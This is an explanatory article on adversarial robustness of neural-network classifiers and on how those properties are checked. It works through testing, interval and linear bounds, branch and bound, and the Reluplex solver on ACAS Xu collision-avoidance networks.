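# Adversarial robustness properties of classifiers and how they are checked by testing and by solvers

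## What a robustness property says and what it means to check it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A mail filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and an image classifier names the object in a photograph. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and engineers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of held-out test inputs they label correctly. Accuracy measures performance on inputs that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker will alter a malicious file to make it pass as harmless. Even a classifier with excellent accuracy can fail on an input that differs from a test example by a change too small for a person to see. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example, and resistance to it adversarial robustness.

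A security property is a checkable statement of robustness that specifies which inputs an attacker may produce and what condition the classifier's output must meet on every one of them. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must, where appropriate, guard against. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that software carries out.

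### Scores, margins and distances

To a classifier, an input x is a list of numbers. For a colour photograph these are the red, green and blue brightness values of each pixel. The classifier computes a score s(x, j) for every class j and answers with the class whose score is highest. If c is the correct class, the margin is the gap between its score and the best score of any rival:

margin(x) = s(x, c) − max over j ≠ c of s(x, j)

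If a classifier gives a picture of a dog scores of 4.1 for "dog", 3.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "truck", the margin is 4.1 − 3.8 = 0.3. A negative margin means the answer is wrong, and a margin of zero means two classes tie, so the input lies on the decision boundary between them.

Local robustness at one input x is then a short formula:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: margin(x′) > 0

The double bars stand for a distance, ε is the perturbation budget, and c remains the correct class of the original x. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses this version, which requires the classifier to assign class c to every x′ in the neighbourhood. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) requires only that x′ get the same class as x. The two versions agree, ties aside, wherever the classifier labels x correctly. Where it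 labels x wrongly, the second version can still hold, and the classifier then gives the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood. Robust accuracy avoids this problem by counting only inputs that the classifier labels correctly before perturbation.

Three distances are most common in the literature, and the same ε means something different in each. L∞ is the largest change to any single input value. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so the common L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by up to eight levels. L2, the Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of altered pixels; *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) counts a pixel as altered if any of its three colours differs.

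CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, and turning one black pixel white produces a change of nearly the same length, 1.73. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the first change, and an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the second. None of these three distances measures whether the picture still shows the same thing, which is what people care about. A photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels can be far from the original in all three.

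One can also measure the minimal adversarial distance instead of checking robustness at a fixed ε. This is the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ (strictly, the infimum) over all x′ that the classifier gets wrong. Local robustness holds for every budget below this distance and fails for every budget above it. For example, Izza and Marques-Silva trained a toy classifier on five numbers, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The trained model answers 1 whenever 0.93198992·x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0, which puts its boundary at about 0.6946. The point 0.4 lies 0.295 from the boundary, but 0.7 lies only 0.0054 from it. The model has 100% accuracy on the five training points, but it is robust at only four of them with a budget of 0.01 and at only three with a budget of 0.3.

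### The papers of 2013 and the threat model

Research on fooling learned filters began well before the term "adversarial examples" was in use. Serban and colleagues trace it back to 2004, when Dalvi and co-workers, followed by Lowd and Meek, got messages past linear spam detectors by changing the text. Two papers from 2013 gave the subject its present form. One of them, the conference paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, posted online in 2017), treats evasion as an optimisation problem. Starting from a malicious sample, the attack searches within a maximum distance for the sample with the lowest "malicious" score. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and moves back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leads outside it.

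Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean length, that makes a network assign it a chosen wrong class while keeping all pixel values valid. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the chosen class, and tuned the weight by line search. They report success for every network and image they tried.

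Their most important finding for testing is that random noise can miss errors that tailored changes expose. One of their handwritten-digit classifiers, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, dropped to 0% accuracy on its own training images under tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. On the same network, random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

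*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits Biggio and co-workers with the first demonstration that optimisation could defeat learned classifiers, while *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and co-workers with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples. These claims are compatible because earlier work on evasion did not require the changes to be tiny, whereas Szegedy and co-workers startled readers by showing that a change nobody could see could defeat a deep network.

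An attack or a defence means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong class or a particular one. Biggio and colleagues add that shifting the decision threshold easily stops a sample that only just crosses the boundary, so a sensible attacker aims for an error the classifier makes with high confidence. The attacker may have the entire trained model (the white-box case) or only the ability to submit inputs and read answers (the black-box case). An attacker with less than full access can still collect similar data, label it by querying the target, and train a surrogate model to attack instead. What the attacker may change depends as much on the application as on a distance limit. In a malicious PDF file, for example, the attacker can only add content, because removing it is not feasible.

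The robustness formula covers every permitted x′, however an attacker finds it, so a proof holds even against an attacker with the full source code and unlimited time. A failed attack is evidence only about attackers who search in roughly the same way.

Serban and colleagues doubt that security justifies the emphasis on tiny changes, because often no person inspects the input, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign. They see small budgets as a test of tolerance to things like sensor wear. This is a fair objection to many choices of ε and distance, and anyone who claims a security benefit should answer it. It does not affect the logic of checking, because a property that permits large changes has the same form.

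### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input. On a continuous input space, no classifier that uses more than one class can guarantee that a change of size ε or less never alters the class of any input, though a buyer would prefer that guarantee. If inputs a and b receive different classes, one can move from a to b in a straight line, in steps no longer than ε. The class at the end differs from the class at the start, so at least one step changes it. The same argument applies to digital images for every L∞ budget of at least 1/255, because one can turn any image into any other by changing one value by one level at a time.

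Izza and Marques-Silva prove a result of this kind and conclude that a classifier some tool has declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be, and that efforts at certification are futile. This seems to go too far, because their theorem guarantees a bad point somewhere in the input space, whereas a local proof concerns one neighbourhood. In their example, no point within 0.1 of 0.4 belongs to class 1, even though there is a boundary at 0.6946. But they are right that local proofs, however many, give no guarantee for inputs outside the neighbourhoods they cover.

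A global property therefore needs a further condition. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) proposed one based on confidence, which a network obtains by converting its scores into positive numbers that add up to one and taking the largest. If the network is confident at x, every input within ε of x must receive the same class. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found this too strict and weakened it. Their version forbids a change of class only when the network is confident at both inputs:

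for all x, y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, confidence(x) > τ and confidence(y) > τ: class(x) = class(y)

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that takes a single number x and gives class 0 the score x and class 1 the score 0. Its confidence exceeds 75% only when x is above 1.099 or below −1.099. With ε = 1.5, the strict version fails because the input 1.1 is a confident 0 and the input −0.4, which is 1.5 away, is an unconfident 1. The weaker version holds because the two confident regions are about 2.2 apart. The weaker version makes sense for a system that refers unconfident answers to a person, but much less for one that acts on them anyway.

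Other authors place the condition elsewhere. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires a sufficient margin at the starting input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives the classifier an extra answer, in effect "cannot certify", and requires that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different ordinary classes. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an older definition that limits how much the scores may change and doesn't mention the class. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small change can still swap the top two scores. Global properties also take more computation to check, because the software must analyze two runs of the network at once. Athavale and colleagues report that earlier tools could handle at most 15 ReLU neurons (units that compute max(0, z)), while their own handles networks with up to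 500.

### Checking as a search for a counterexample

Each of these properties consists of an assumption about the input and an assertion about the output. For local robustness, the assumption is that x′ lies within ε of x, and the assertion is that the margin at x′ is positive. For a global property, the input is a pair of points, and each point goes through its own copy of the classifier. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example in which f returns its input unchanged, the assumption is that x is within 0.1 of 1, and the assertion is that f(x) is at least 1. The input 0.99 satisfies the assumption but violates the assertion, so the property is false.

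Checking a property means searching for a counterexample, an input like that 0.99. An adversarial example is a counterexample to local robustness. The query given to a solver combines the assumption with the negation of the assertion. As *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) sets out, the solver returns SAT, for "satisfiable", when it has found a counterexample, and UNSAT when none exists. UNSAT therefore means that the property holds, which confuses newcomers.

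The simplest search is testing, which means producing a permitted x′, running the classifier and comparing the classes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes local robustness in this role as a test oracle, a rule that decides whether a test passes. Testing cannot try every permitted x′ for an image because there are too many. Under the 8/255 budget, a CIFAR-10 photograph with no values near pure black or white has 17 permitted levels for each of its 3,072 numbers, which gives 17 to the power 3,072 permitted images, a number with 3,780 digits. Attacks choose candidates far better than random sampling does but still try only a few, whereas a verifier reasons about the whole set at once.

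Suppose m is the lowest margin anywhere in the permitted set. Every x′ that an attack tries has a margin of at least m, so a single try with a negative margin shows that the property is violated. A verifier computes a lower bound on m, and if that bound is positive, the property is proven. If the bound is negative and no attack has succeeded, the query is undecided. The property may be true but the bound too loose to prove it, or the property may be false but no counterexample has been found.

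A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if it would settle every query given enough time. Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes the requirement that reported counterexamples be genuine in soundness, while *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes it in completeness. The worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network, so a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves queries undecided.

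Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the classifier on it, but trusting a proof requires trusting the program that produced it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out a difficult case, in which one verifier claims a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. The claim may be correct, or the verifier may have a bug that nobody can expose.

Over a whole test set, the three outcomes put the true robust accuracy between two measurable figures. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a sound verifier has proven local robustness. All of those inputs really are robust, so the true share cannot be lower. Attack-tested accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly and that survived every attack tried. All the others really do fail, so the true share cannot be higher. The undecided inputs make up the gap:

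certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack-tested accuracy

De Palma gives both figures for networks trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, these networks label 55.18% of unaltered images correctly on average. Under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, 36.40% are still labelled correctly, and a verifier with at most 600 seconds per image proves 35.05% robust. The true robust accuracy lies between those last two figures, a gap of 1.35 percentage points. A network of the same design trained only on attacked images scores higher on both unaltered images (78.16%) and images under attack (41.62%), but the verifier could certify none of its answers on the first 500 test images. Failing to certify an answer does not show that an attack exists, so this network's true robust accuracy could be almost anything up to the attack-tested figure.

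The certified and attack-tested accuracies must also be measured on the same images. Certified accuracy can't then be the higher of the two. For one of his networks on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, De Palma lists a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an attack-tested accuracy of 32.30%. The certified figure is higher because it covers only the first 500 test images, which happened to be slightly easier than the rest.

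## A two-neuron classifier checked by tests, bounds and case analysis

A classifier with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand, and it already shows how random tests, attacks and bounds can each fail to settle a query. The inputs are x1 and x2, the unaltered input is (0, 0), and the perturbation budget is 1 in L∞ distance. The attacker may therefore pick any point of the square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The network computes two hidden values:

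h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The correct class has a fixed score c, and the only other class has the score h1 + h2, so the margin is c − h1 − h2. At (0, 0) both hidden values are 0, so the margin is c. Local robustness requires the margin to stay positive over the whole square.

A ReLU either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. The square's two diagonals separate these possibilities and cut the square into four triangles of equal area, with a simple formula for the margin in each:

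| Triangle | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | negative | negative | c | c |
| Top | positive | negative | c − (x1 + x2) | c − 2 |
| Bottom | negative | positive | c − (x1 − x2) | c − 2 |
| Right | positive | positive | c − 2·x1 | c − 2 |

The classifier's lowest margin is c − 2, which occurs at every point on the right-hand edge, where x1 = 1. The property is false when c = 1.5, because the margin falls to −0.5, and true when c = 2.5, because the margin never falls below 0.5. Nobody can write out such a table for a network of realistic size, so a checker has to reach the answer another way.

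### Random tests and a gradient attack

For c = 1.5, a test exposes the error if it lands where h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. In the right-hand triangle this happens when x1 is above 0.75, a strip of area 0.4375. The top and bottom triangles each add a corner of area 0.0625. The violations cover a total area of 0.5625, about 14% of the square's area of 4. A uniformly random test misses them with probability 0.859, and ten independent tests all miss with probability 0.859^10, about 22%. It takes 31 tests to reduce that probability below 1%.

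Random testing becomes much less likely to find a violation as violations get rarer. With c = 1.99 the property is still false, but the violations cover only 0.25% of the square, and a thousand random tests miss all of them about 8% of the time. The problem is more extreme for the handwritten-digit network on which Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with tailored changes.

A gradient attack, like the one Biggio and colleagues used, steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. At (0.5, 0) both neurons are on and the margin is 1.5 − 2·x1 = 0.5. Its gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each input, is (−2, 0), so the attack increases x1 and leaves x2 unchanged. With a step size of 0.25, it reaches (1, 0), where the margin is −0.5, which disproves the property.

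The same attack never moves if it starts from (−0.5, 0). Both neurons are off there, so the margin is 1.5 at every nearby point and the gradient is zero. The same happens from any start in the left-hand triangle. It also happens from the unaltered input (0, 0), because software usually defines the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero as zero.

Random restarts help a great deal here. From any point inside the other three triangles, enough small steps lead to a violation, so a single random start fails one time in four, and ten starts all fail about once in a million. Restarts give no such assurance for large networks. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a handwritten "eight" with an L∞ budget of 0.1, using 200 gradient steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst image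 the attack found as an "eight", but an exact solver found a permitted change that switched the classification to "two". Gowal and colleagues explain that the attack missed the violations because they lay in a corner of the permitted region, which steps of a fixed size can overshoot, and because the gradient pointed elsewhere over much of the region.

With c = 2.5, the attack from (0.5, 0) again ends at (1, 0), where the margin is now 0.5. No attack can succeed, because the square contains no counterexample. But the attack shows only that it found none, which was also the result when it got stuck with c = 1.5, where the property is false. To tell the two cases apart, a checker needs a statement about every point of the square.

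### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic gives such a statement with the least computation. It replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Since x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2. With c = 2.5, the margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is correct, but because it is negative, it doesn't settle whether the margin can fall below zero.

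The bound is 2 below the true minimum of 0.5 because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The value h1 = 2 requires the input (1, 1), and h2 = 2 requires (1, −1). Interval arithmetic computes a range for each hidden value but does not account for both depending on the same x2.

For larger networks, Gowal and colleagues describe each layer's ranges by a vector of midpoints μ and a vector of half-widths r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

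new μ = W·μ + b

new r = |W|·r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. In the example the midpoints are 0 and the half-widths are 1 + 1 = 2, as before. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range separately. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

How loose interval bounds are depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have good interval bounds. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, intervals alone gave a certified accuracy of 91.79%, and a far slower solver raised it only to 91.95%. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, where intervals gave 44.12% and the solver 50.02%. De Palma notes that interval bounds, although the loosest, have worked better in such training than tighter ones. Certifying a network that was not trained this way usually requires a tighter method.

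### A straight line above each neuron

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output is at least 0 and at least z, and it is at most

u·(z − l) / (u − l)

This upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. Interval arithmetic gives the first values of l and u. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. The gap between the line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where the line has height 1 and the ReLU outputs 0.

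Adding the two upper lines gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

margin ≥ 2.5 − (x1 + 2) = 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5

The two x2 terms cancel because this calculation keeps the connection between the neurons, which the interval bounds lost. The bound rises from −1.5 to −0.5 but remains inconclusive. A better choice of line would not help, because Ehlers's constraints already describe the smallest convex region around each ReLU taken on its own, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.

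Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extend the calculation to many layers. They start at the output and replace each neuron with a line, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. A neuron that lowers the margin needs its upper line, as here, and a neuron that raises the margin needs a lower line. The result is a linear bound w·x + b, and its minimum over an L∞ budget ε around x₀ is

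w·x₀ + b − ε·(sum of the absolute values of w)

In the example, w = (−1, 0), b = 0.5, x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, which again gives −0.5. Zhang and colleagues report that the method produces a robustness guarantee for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

The lines are sometimes enough to prove a property. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network whose two ReLUs receive x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2, with both inputs between −2 and 2. Its output is minus the sum of the two ReLUs, and the property requires an output above −5. Intervals give a lower bound of −8, but the lines give −4 and prove the property at once. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 for this bound, which must be an error because the output at (2, 2) is −4.) At the worst point, (2, 2), one neuron's input is at the top of its range and the other's is at the bottom, and both lines touch the ReLU there. In the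 present example, the second neuron's input at the worst point, (1, 1), is 0, where the gap between the line and the ReLU is widest.

### Splitting the query into cases

Branch and bound removes the gap by looking at a neuron's two possibilities separately. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, set out the procedure as a loop over a list of open cases, which at first holds only the original query:

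1. Take an open case and search it for a counterexample. If the search finds one, stop, because the property is false.
2. Otherwise compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. If it is not, choose a neuron whose sign is still open and replace the case with two new ones, one in which the neuron's input is at least 0 and one in which it is negative.
4. When no open case remains, the property is proven.

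The bound itself can suggest where to look for a counterexample. With c = 1.5 the linear bound is −0.5 − x1, which is lowest at x1 = 1. Running the classifier at (1, 0), one of the points on that edge, gives a margin of −0.5 and ends the search immediately, with no gradient needed. With c = 2.5 the same point has a margin of 0.5, so the procedure has to split:

```
whole square: margin ≥ −0.5, undecided
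├── x1 + x2 ≤ 0: margin ≥ 0.5, proven
└── x1 + x2 ≥ 0: margin ≥ −0.5, undecided
    ├── x1 − x2 ≤ 0: margin ≥ 0.5, proven
    └── x1 − x2 ≥ 0: margin ≥ 0.5, proven
```

If x1 + x2 is at most 0, then h1 is 0. Since h2 is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5.

If x1 + x2 is at least 0, then h1 is exactly x1 + x2, but x1 − x2 can still be anything from −2 to 2, so we still bound h2 by its line. The sum h1 + h2 is then at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). The lower bound on the margin is therefore still −0.5, and the second neuron needs a split as well. If x1 − x2 is at most 0, then h2 is 0 and the margin is 2.5 − (x1 + x2), which is at least 0.5. If x1 − x2 is at least 0, the margin is 2.5 − 2·x1, which is also at least 0.5. The three leaves of the tree cover the whole square, so the property holds at every point in it.

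The kind of bound matters even after the last split. In the final leaf both neurons are on, but plain intervals still allow h1 and h2 to take any values between 0 and 2, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin. Splitting on neurons makes a verifier complete only if it also tracks how the neurons depend on the inputs. Once every sign is fixed, the network is linear on that piece, and a linear program (a minimisation under linear constraints) finds its exact minimum. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes linear programming as a typical way to bound the intermediate cases too.

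Interval bounds can complete the proof if one splits the inputs instead of the neurons. Cutting the range of x2 into five strips of width 0.4 is enough, because within each strip h1 + h2 is at most 2.4 and the margin is at least 0.1. Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting works very well on small networks with few inputs but is often inadequate for large ones, where the inputs are only a small fraction of the places one could split.

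Ehlers also has a method that avoids splitting in this example. It assumes that a counterexample exists and uses that assumption to narrow the ranges. A counterexample with c = 2.5 needs h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. The sum is at most x1 + 2, so x1 must be at least 0.5, and x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 must both be at least −0.5. On the narrower range from −0.5 to 2, the upper line becomes 0.8·z + 0.4, so the sum is at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which never exceeds 2.4. This contradicts the assumption and proves the property. Tightening the ranges does not always decide a query alone, so Ehlers combines it with a search over the neurons' signs.

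### Why the number of cases can double with each neuron

Only an undecided neuron, one whose input range includes both signs, needs a split. Each split replaces one case with two, so k undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ leaves. The example has two undecided neurons but needed three leaves instead of four, because the first case closed without a split on the second neuron. With 20 undecided neurons the maximum is just over a million leaves, and with 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

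The number of undecided neurons depends on the budget as well as the network. Around the input (0.5, 0) with a budget of 0.1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both stay between 0.3 and 0.7, so both neurons stay on and the query needs no split. Bunel and colleagues observe that a query's difficulty depends on ε and not only on the network's size. They also found that the order of splitting matters, and they choose the next neuron by quickly estimating how much splitting it would raise the lower bound.

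Such choices can close cases early but do not remove the exponential worst case, which every known exact method shares because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban illustrate the practical effect. They used a verifier to find which pixels of an image can vary without changing the predicted class. On networks with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard procedure ran for several hours per image and found no counterexample.

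## Collision-avoidance networks and the Reluplex solver

Before 2017, tools for checking neural networks could handle only very small ones, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver of the same name that could handle networks with 300 ReLU neurons. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks that give an aircraft turning advice when another aircraft comes near. Most of the properties they checked are rules for a whole region of flight situations, rather than for perturbations of a given input within a set budget. One such rule is that the network must never output a clear-path result when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

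### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (stay on course), or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The original design looked up each advisory in a table of over 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

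Seven quantities describe a situation. Five are inputs to a network: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ in which it lies, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. The other two determine which network to use: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. This makes 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and one output score per advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, unlike an image classifier, which chooses the class with the highest.

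Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then s(x, clear of conflict) > min over j of s(x, j)

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The two aircraft are at most 550 metres apart and would meet in less than a second, so "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The first property limits a score instead of the choice of advisory. If the intruder is distant and much slower (ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60), the score of "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500.

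Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the third property covers a continuous five-dimensional region, so no finite number of tests can check every point in it.

### Repairing first and splitting late

Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. It builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. The input ranges, the weighted sums inside the network and the negated requirement on the output are all linear, and only the ReLUs in a query are not. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and treats h = ReLU(z) as a separate constraint.

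The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable and corrects violated constraints one after another. If a variable is outside its permitted range, the method moves it back and adjusts the variables that the equations tie to it. An operation known as a pivot rewrites the equations when the variable cannot be changed directly. If every variable that could help has already reached its limit, the constraints have no solution. Reluplex extends this tolerance for temporary violations to the ReLUs:

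1. Correct all linear constraints and ranges with the simplex method. If this is impossible, close the current case, because it contains no counterexample.
2. Look for a neuron whose h differs from ReLU(z). If there is none, the current values are a counterexample and the answer is SAT.
3. Otherwise repair that neuron by changing h to fit z or z to fit h, and go back to step 1.
4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the query into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.

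When every case has closed without a counterexample, the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the repairs on a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, where z1 = x, z2 = −x and the output is y = h1 + h2. The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1. (They describe the output as always equal to the input. Their equations actually give |x|, which is the same thing on this range.)

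| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, and h1 with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 should be ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Raise z1 to fit h1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z1 should equal x |
| Raise x, and lower z2 with it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The solver finds x = 0.5 without splitting on either neuron. A solver that first lists the on/off patterns would have four cases to consider.

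### Why most of the 2³⁰⁰ cases never come up

Reluplex avoids checking most of the 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns because one contradiction can rule out many of them at once. If the constraints become impossible to satisfy after 22 nested splits, the solver can skip all 2²⁷⁸ settings of the other 278 neurons.

Reluplex also fixes many neurons without splitting. During the search, the equations imply narrower ranges for the variables, and once a neuron's input range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is fixed. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed all the others. When a contradiction appears, the solver traces which split caused it. For example, if a contradiction found after the eighth split already follows from the fifth, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

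The solver showed that the third property held on all 42 networks tested, taking an average of 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network. The test excluded the three networks for a previous "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds of remaining vertical separation. Showing that the first property held on 41 networks took 110 hours in total, and the solver timed out on the other four. It also timed out on the seventh property, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large and covers nearly every position of the intruder.

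Two of the properties were false. Property 8 requires a network whose last advisory was "weak left" to either repeat it or answer "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large. After 11 hours the solver found an input that violates this property and for which the network's output differs from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The developers decided that these networks were acceptable and the property was too strict, because the networks are meant to favour the previous advisory. A solver can only check a network against the properties it is given. Even the proven properties concern single advisories, and showing that following the advisories prevents collisions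 would require a further proof about the aircraft's movements.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with several existing solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions, allowing four hours for each query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. The optimisation package Gurobi solved three within a second and timed out on the five that needed case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The SMT solvers calculate with exact fractions, whereas Reluplex uses rounded floating-point numbers, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and recomputes the equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee soundness.

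### A logic puzzle inside a network

No solver is likely to be fast on every query of this kind. Katz and colleagues argue this by translating the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a question about a ReLU network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", to be solved by making each variable true or false so that every clause holds. No known method solves all such puzzles in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's length, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

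The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − A. A clause with the alternatives q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

which is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether the output can equal the number of clauses. Any input that achieves this solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be a fast puzzle solver.

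This only works if the inputs really are 0 or 1, and a network accepts fractions. Take the two clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A". They contradict each other, yet A = 0.5 gives both the value 1. Katz and colleagues therefore added neurons that were supposed to keep every input close to 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, these neurons compute ReLU(0.01 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.99), and the result has to lie between 0 and 0.01. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this fails, because every x from 0 to 1 passes the test. At x = 0.5, for instance, the result is 0. Their replacement is

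ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof. A problem is NP-complete if it is at least as hard as problems like 3-SAT and if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but did not show that its numbers can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of which neurons are on. Fixing that list leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The ReLUs are therefore the source of the difficulty. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) likewise notes that every such query is a linear program in a network without ReLUs.

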